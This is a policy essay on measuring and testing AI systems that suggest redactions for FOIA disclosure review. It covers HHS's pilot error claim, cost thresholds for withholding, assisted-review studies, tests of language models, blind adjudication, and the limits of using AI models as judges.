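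In its description, the agency stresses shorter processing times. Measuring whether the redactions are right will be harder than in declassification, because the tool suggests redactions first and a person then accepts or rejects them. Officers become responsible for what the requester sees if they remove a suggested redaction, but can blame the software if they leave it in place. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean that the suggestions are good, that the officers are busy, or that they don't want to be responsible for releasing a name. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida told the Post that such tools could be very powerful instruments of secrecy.

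The Department of Health and Human Services has published a performance figure. Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported on its pilot on 30 November. The system searches for records, removes duplicates, proposes redactions and gives a reason for each decision with reference to agency guidance. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* claims that records submitted for review have met "the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI, which the State Department made compulsory in its own communications that October, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.)

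The overview doesn't define an error or name the reference standard. In one test, the system made 148,813 redactions on 13,089 pages in just over eight hours. A 5 per cent error rate would mean about 7,400 mistakes if it were measured per redaction, or about 650 pages with at least one mistake if it were measured per page. If errors are instead sensitive passages the system missed, the number of redactions doesn't help to interpret the rate.

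HHS says that its analysts review and approve every suggestion, so the figure probably means that they changed fewer than 5 per cent. It would then measure how often analysts agreed with the system after seeing its answer and its reasons, and it would depend on how closely they looked. Checking every redaction in that one test would take more than 200 hours at five seconds each. HHS refers elsewhere to "the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people read only some of the pages, at least in the test.

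According to HHS, the system left no name, personal address or identifying number uncovered on those pages. This result is useful because a missed identity number can do real harm, but it measures only missed redactions. A program that blacked out every word would get the same result. The system averaged 11 redactions a page, and HHS doesn't report how many of them covered the names of officials acting in public roles or other text that the law required it to release.

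## Choosing and testing a better target for disclosure review

HHS's claim of an error rate below 5 per cent is hard to interpret because HHS never defined an error. An office can avoid this problem by deciding what a correct decision is before it trains or buys a system. It then needs examples labelled with the correct decisions, a rule for acting on uncertain scores, and a test whose answers don't come from the system or the reviewers whose decisions trained it.

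### Writing down the target

Developers usually start with existing labels. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) compares software on diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. It treats the officials' original markings, such as "secret", as correct and calls them "uniquely reliable as a source of real ground-truth sensitivity labels". Like the markings that Souza and colleagues used, these markings don't show whether an office may legally withhold the text now.

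The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency withhold a passage only if it falls within an exemption. Since 2016, the agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits release. A label that records only "exempt" doesn't show whether the passage meets this harm test, which reviewers had no statutory duty to apply before 2016. The target for a FOIA system should therefore be whether a passage meets both requirements on the day the agency decides.

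The office can then split the target into questions about what the facts are, what the rule requires and how to weigh the consequences, because different people can answer each. One exemption covers the *deliberative process privilege*, which protects internal advice. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) explains that the text must come before the agency's decision and express an opinion or recommendation. The table uses a memo recommending a new grant programme as an example.

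| | Question about the memo | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | When did the author write it, and when did the agency decide? Is the advice already public? | Dated records and the agency's own publications |
| Rule | Is this sentence advice, or does it report a fact or a settled policy? | Senior reviewers and lawyers who know the court rulings |
| Weighing | Would release now make officials less frank, or mislead the public about the agency's reasons? | Senior officials, who give written reasons |

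Splitting the decision makes errors easier to fix. If the system has the wrong date for a memo, someone can correct the date. The date alone can settle a case, because this privilege doesn't apply to records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. If reviewers disagree about what counts as advice, the office needs a clearer guideline. But the system shouldn't just add up the factual answers, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that this overstates how often people think a rule applies. For some passages, someone who has read the rule needs to label whether it applies.

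### Where the labels can come from

The most useful source of labels is a random sample that senior reviewers adjudicate, with "arguable" as a permitted answer. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project that used language models to find doubtful labels. Two experts independently judged each example where the models and the original label disagreed. They saw the examples in random order, without the original labels or the models' answers, and then discussed their differences. The discussion raised their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, from 0.49 to 0.85.

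That increase doesn't prove that the experts reached the right answers, since Webber's students also agreed more once they worked together. The experts judged only disagreements, as Oot did in the Verizon study. A disclosure office should also include documents on which everyone agrees in its adjudication. Its senior reviewers may share the office's habits, so at least one adjudicator should come from outside, perhaps from the body that hears its appeals.

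Appeal and court rulings come from people with the authority to overrule the office, but they cover only refusals that someone contested. American judges often rule from an agency's written description of the documents without reading them, so a ruling may give little guidance on a particular sentence.

Errors found after release fill part of that gap. In February 2026, for example, the US Justice Department wrote a letter about redactions it had missed in the files it published on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such errors show what kind of text the office failed to redact. But the Epstein files had an enormous readership, and a missed redaction in an ordinary release may go unnoticed. These errors also provide no examples of text that an office should have released. If an office wrongly withholds a document and nobody appeals, only the adjudicated sample can reveal the mistake, so that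 sample has to include withheld documents.

### How certain the system should be before it withholds

Let p be the probability that a passage is exempt, in the full sense that includes foreseeable harm. Let C_R be the cost of wrongly releasing an exempt passage and C_W the cost of wrongly withholding one that isn't exempt. A correct decision costs nothing. Releasing the passage then has an expected cost of pC_R, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_W. Withholding is cheaper when

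pC_R > (1 − p)C_W, which is the same as p > C_W / (C_R + C_W).

If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong withholding, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. The threshold depends only on this ratio, and a ratio of nine to one gives the 0.1 used earlier.

The formula works only if p is the probability that a passage is exempt, rather than the probability that a reviewer would withhold it. The probabilities must also be accurate, so about 2 per cent of the passages that score 0.02 should turn out to be exempt. The office can check this on its adjudicated sample. The costs should affect only what the office does when it is unsure whether a passage is exempt. Officials already weigh privacy and the public interest when they decide on an exemption. If they also raised C_R for every passage about a private person, they would count privacy twice.

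With a threshold as low as 2 per cent, an office that withheld everything above it could black out 50 passages to protect one, and would have to justify the other 49 if a requester sued. The costs are therefore more useful for deciding which passages a person should read. If a careful human check costs C_H and always finds the right answer, checking has a lower expected cost than releasing when pC_R > C_H, and a lower expected cost than withholding when (1 − p)C_W > C_H. With C_R = 50, C_W = 1 and C_H = 0.2, a person should read every passage that scores between 0.4 and 80 per cent. The office may still want someone to confirm the passages above 80 per cent, as the State Department does with every exemption.

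If the office chooses the costs alone, it will probably set C_R too high, because its staff take the blame for wrong releases. Publishing the ratio would at least let requesters and the people named in files object to it.

### An invented archive

Suppose an archive has 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are exempt. Human reviewers withhold 1,900 of the exempt documents and 4,000 that are not exempt. A system that copies the reviewers perfectly does the same. A better-targeted system withholds the same 1,900, another 50 exempt documents, and 500 of the 4,000. The table adds a cautious system, which withholds everything the reviewers did plus another 3,550 non-exempt documents, and a rule that releases everything. A wrong release has a weight of 50 and a wrong withholding has a weight of 1.

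| | Exempt documents released | Other documents withheld | Total errors | Agreement with reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 100% | 9,000 |
| Better-targeted system | 50 | 500 | 550 | 96.45% | 3,000 |
| Cautious system | 100 | 7,550 | 7,650 | 96.45% | 12,550 |
| Release everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 94.1% | 100,000 |

An office that bought the system with the highest agreement would get the perfect copy, which costs three times as much as the better-targeted system. The office also couldn't use agreement to tell the better-targeted system from the cautious one, although the cautious one makes 14 times as many errors.

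Counting errors without weighting them by harm is also misleading. Releasing everything produces fewer than half as many errors as the reviewers made, but 11 times as much weighted harm. This result depends on the weights. Releasing everything would do less harm than the reviewers if a wrong release were less than about 2.1 times as harmful as a wrong withholding. The better-targeted system does better than the copy under any weights because it makes fewer errors of each kind.

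In a real archive, nobody knows the values in the first three columns. The office can still choose between the copy and the better-targeted system without adjudicating all 100,000 documents. The two systems make the same decision on 96,450 of them, so any errors there count equally against both. A senior official could rule on a random 200 of the other 3,550 without knowing which system gave which answer, and would find the better-targeted system right every time. That system's 550 remaining errors are all in documents on which the two agree, so the office would have to sample those documents to estimate how many errors it still makes.

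### Assisted review against manual review

The best-known test of software against human reviewers using adjudicated answers is Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article on technology-assisted review. In *assisted review*, people label a small part of a collection and software uses their work to find the rest. Grossman and Cormack compared the results of two teams from the TREC 2009 contest with the decisions of the contest's first-pass reviewers, scoring both against the answers that stood after appeals. The teams' members had read an average of 1.9 per cent of the 836,165 emails and attachments. The first-pass reviewers had read samples, from which Grossman and Cormack estimated how a complete manual review would have scored.

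| Request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Shredding documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

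The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall isn't statistically significant. The results therefore support the claim that assisted review finds about as much as manual review with far fewer false alarms.

A modest error rate can produce a precision of 5 per cent when responsive documents are rare. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 documents concerned prepay transactions. Reviewers who wrongly accepted about 4 per cent of the rest would have flagged some 36,000 irrelevant documents. The reviewers had probably misunderstood the request, and better instructions might have removed much of the gap.

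Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), list their critics' objections. The reviewers may have been poorly trained or supervised, and may have read the requests differently from the senior lawyers who ruled on appeals. The teams may have put in unusual skill or effort. The appeals may also have favoured the teams, because the teams contested only labels they disagreed with and the senior lawyers knew the circumstances of the dispute. Those lawyers had also been available to advise the teams during the contest.

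Grossman and Cormack also acknowledged in 2011 that they had picked two of 11 teams because they already knew these had done best. One of the two was Cormack's. The precision result held after they applied a statistical correction for choosing among 11. The correction accounts for luck, but it doesn't show that an ordinary office could match the best teams. Cormack's team reported a fairly modest 118 hours of work for four requests, while the other team didn't disclose its hours. The lack of blinding is harder to answer, because the senior lawyers' rulings determined which answers counted as correct.

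The 2017 study was partly a reply. Its first experiment used an older TREC collection of 567,528 documents and 49 search topics. For each topic, one assessor's answers served as the reference standard, and two other assessors had judged documents separately. Most assessors were former analysts at the US National Security Agency, so their errors were unlikely to come from lack of skill. Cormack and Grossman simulated a process in which software repeatedly picks the documents most likely to be relevant and one of the two other assessors judges them. When the software and that assessor disagreed, the second one decided.

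This process had a recall of 64 per cent and a precision of 82 per cent, compared with 57 and 69 per cent for an assessor reading everything, and people looked at only about 4 per cent of the documents. The software saved nearly all of the reading and improved precision. Recall was 55 per cent when no second person looked at the disputed documents, so the gain in recall came from that second look.

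The second experiment used 401,960 emails from the administration of Tim Kaine, a former governor of Virginia. Roger Christman, the state's senior records archivist, had classified them by hand. More than two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier decisions. His two decisions differed on 901 emails, so he judged those a third time to settle the reference answers. Averaged over three classification tasks, the assisted process had a precision of 88 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for Christman's original review. Its recall was 93 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the original review, a difference that could be chance. The assisted process took its second opinions from Christman's second set of judgements, which also helped to settle the reference answers. Some of the improvement may come from this overlap.

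One of the three tasks, finding emails that the archive had to restrict, is close to disclosure review. On this task, the assisted process cut the number of emails to be read from 146,594 to 38,048. Recall fell from 98 to 95 per cent and precision rose from 75 to 80 per cent. For every 1,000 emails that should have been restricted, those figures imply the following errors.

| | Restricted emails missed | Open emails wrongly restricted | Cost at 50 to 1 |
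|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 20 | 327 | 1,327 |
| Assisted review | 50 | 238 | 2,738 |

Cormack and Grossman's summary score, F1, which gives recall and precision equal weight, rose from 0.84 to 0.87 with the assisted process. But if a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the assisted process's errors did twice as much harm overall. They would do less harm only if a wrong release were less than about three times as bad, a ratio that is approximate because the published percentages are rounded. An office might still prefer the assisted process because it saves so much reading, and could use some of the time saved to look for missed emails.

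### Tests of language models

Language-model products now compete with the kind of software in those studies. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a comparison of two products from the company Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's decisions, recall was 88 per cent for the language-model product and 64 per cent for a review using the older machine-learning product.

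In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different tasks. The language model's answers were final. In the older process, junior lawyers read the documents that the software selected and made the final decisions. They rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have reached a recall much above two-thirds in that process. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both products, recall was 64 per cent for the older one and 59.5 per cent for the language model. Without those decisions, it was 97 and 88 per cent respectively.

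The last comparison makes the older product look too good, because that product had sent the lawyers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. If the 97 per cent figure counts all of these as flagged, only about 9 per cent of them were responsive, compared with 29 per cent of those the language model flagged. Cormack and Grossman also advocate a rival method, which they report did about as well as the language model after training on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the language model's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 94 per cent. Cormack and Grossman's conclusion that the methods are comparable seems fair, but Redgrave's headline gap of 24 points was mostly the difference between the expert and the junior lawyers.

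Larooij and Graus tested language models on the deliberative process privilege, using 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Annotators had marked 29 per cent of the sentences as deliberative regardless of context. The researchers compared Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that an agency could run on its own computers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model.

| Prompt | Qwen recall | Qwen precision | Gemini recall | Gemini precision |
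|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46% | 71% | 81% | 55% |
| Rule split into steps | 75% | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Steps and five difficult examples | 80% | 54% | 76% | 56% |
| Vote among up to three copies of the model | 40% | 77% | 79% | 56% |

The small model found many more deliberative sentences when the prompt asked first whether the sentence came before a decision and then whether it expressed an opinion, but it also produced more false positives. The two questions didn't help Gemini. Splitting the rule this way is still good for organising labels, but an office can't assume that splitting the prompt the same way will improve a model's results.

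The labels also cover only the rule, not whether release would cause foreseeable harm. An agency couldn't use this privilege today for records as old as these. A model could match every label and still withhold sentences that the law requires an agency to release. Stronger models than these two might score higher, but that wouldn't change what the labels measure.

### Checking without seeing the system's answer

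A person who has seen a system's answer is a poor judge of whether that answer is right. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a test of this at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on American nuclear weapons. Fourteen staff whose job is to identify classified information each judged 24 roughly paragraph-length excerpts. They saw a correct suggestion with half of the excerpts, a wrong one with a quarter, and none with the rest.

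Correct suggestions made the human classifiers more accurate than they were without help, and wrong suggestions made them less accurate. Accuracy fell most when the machine called a classified excerpt unclassified and explained its answer by listing key terms and highlighting them in the text. In those cases, accuracy was 25 per cent lower than with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions without that explanation had no significant effect, so an explanation can make a bad suggestion more persuasive.

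In a second experiment, seven classifiers read full documents of up to 113 pages with an interactive guide to the rules. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they needed by 42 per cent. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but with so few people the true effect could have been large in either direction. People who accepted a wrong suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected it, so an office can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

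These results support showing suggestions to reviewers during ordinary work if the system is usually right, but not using the same reviewers' approvals to measure how often it is right. To measure that, the office needs *blind checking*, in which the adjudicator sees the document, the legal standard and the relevant facts, but not the system's answer or the earlier reviewer's. The office should include both documents on which the system and reviewers agreed and documents on which they disagreed, put them in random order, and remove old redaction marks. The State Department's checks were not blind in this way, since reviewers apparently knew which decisions were the model's.

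The office can also measure how much suggestions influence its own reviewers by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of documents. If reviewers withhold 12 per cent of passages when they see suggestions and 7 per cent when they don't, the suggestions caused roughly five percentage points of the withholding. A blind adjudicator can then check whether the extra passages were exempt.

### Finding rare and costly errors

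Random sampling works badly when the errors that matter most are rare. In the invented archive, the better-targeted system releases 97,550 documents, of which 50, or about one in 1,950, are exempt. Grossman and Cormack (2018) point out in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that if one document in N is relevant to a search, the searcher has to read kN random documents on average to find k relevant ones. A reviewer would therefore have to read about 19,500 released documents to find ten that should have been withheld.

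An office that reads 2,000 random releases can expect to find one error, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because when a random sample of n documents contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 0.15 per cent, or 146 wrongly released documents. At 50 each, they would cost 7,300, more than twice the total cost of all the system's errors.

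The office can find more errors with the same amount of reading by concentrating on the releases most likely to contain them. Suppose 5,000 of the releases have warning signs, such as a score just below the threshold, an informant's name, or a disagreement between the system and a reviewer, and that 45 of the 50 errors are among them. If the office reads 1,500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the rest, it can expect to find 13 or 14 errors with the same 2,000 readings. To estimate the total, it counts each error found among the 5,000 as about 3.3 errors (5,000/1,500), because it read only three in ten of those documents.

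But even if the 500 documents from the low-risk group contain no errors, there could still be over 500 errors among the other 92,000, possibly of a kind nobody thought to look for. The office needs targeted reading to catch the errors it can anticipate, and as much random reading as it can manage to look for others. Mixing in a few documents with known answers would also test whether the checkers notice rare cases.

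Offices often use search terms or date ranges to narrow a collection before review, so sampling only the documents that reached a reviewer misses any relevant ones that were excluded earlier. Grossman and Cormack (2018) criticise the common practice of checking the quality of the review but ignoring what the narrowing excluded. If an office searches for "bridge inspection" and the critical report is titled "structural survey", the requester would not get the report even if every redaction decision was right.

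### Why AI judges can't replace the adjudicator

Blind adjudication by senior officials is expensive, so an office may want to ask several AI models whether a decision is right and accept their answer when they agree. Their agreement is much less reliable if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 10 per cent of documents and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If instead all three are wrong together on 9 per cent of documents and each is wrong alone on another 1 per cent, each model is still 90 per cent accurate, but a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 11 cases.

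Recent results look more like the second situation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and compared the judgments with human labels. One model, Jev, differs from ordinary language models in that it returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. Even so, on the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, language models from three other companies gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. For another model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent.

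An office might instead send only the doubtful cases to a second model. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this and gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose the ideal cut-off. Larooij and Graus's voting arrangement also had weaknesses. The second copy of the model was given the first copy's answer before producing its own, and voting lowered recall for both models.

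Rao and Callison-Burch's study counts a model as wrong when it differs from the human labels. People may follow unwritten conventions when they grade essays, so the models could be agreeing on a defensible reading of the criteria. The agreement among the models can't show which reading is right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) found an even larger gap when people and models judged whether later research had answered questions in astronomy. Leading models agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.60, while two careful human annotators had a kappa of only 0.17. The models' agreement with the more expert annotator was between 0.17 and 0.26. Mao concluded that the categories were too unclear to support reliable scores, which the agreement among the models alone would not have revealed. Mao's study had only 90 items and two human annotators, so the exact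 figures could easily change.

AI models can still help the adjudicator by flagging decisions for a second look when they disagree, but their agreement doesn't justify leaving a document out of the sample.

### Testing against the purposes of the law

A system can make good decisions on individual passages and still fail to improve disclosure, for example if checking its suggestions takes longer than reviewing without them. Adam Marshall, who has spent more than a decade litigating information requests for journalists, addresses this in *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). He proposes that agencies first assess the risk of using AI at each stage of a request, based on how likely and how serious any harm would be. He considers acknowledging a request or removing duplicate files low-risk, and the decisions at the core of FOIA high-risk.

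Agencies would then test whether a tool serves the law's central values, which Marshall summarises as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. One of his examples is measuring whether an AI search tool shortens response times. Faster responses are needed because Americans filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and the backlog also reached a record high. According to Marshall, the Justice Department has still not issued the guidance on AI that a subcommittee he served on called for in 2024.

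A test needs to measure his two values together. An office could answer faster by accepting every redaction a tool suggests, and it could disclose more by releasing exempt documents. In the invented archive, the reviewers release 94,000 of the 98,000 non-exempt documents, or 95.9 per cent, and the better-targeted system releases 99.5 per cent. Releasing everything would score 100 per cent and be the fastest option, so a test also has to count the exempt documents released, which Marshall's framework treats as part of risk.

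An agency could test the tool by randomly assigning incoming requests to staff who have it and staff who don't. It would compare how long each group took, including time spent on appeals and corrections. An adjudicator who doesn't know which group made each decision would then read a sample from both to estimate how much non-exempt text each group withheld and how much exempt text it released.
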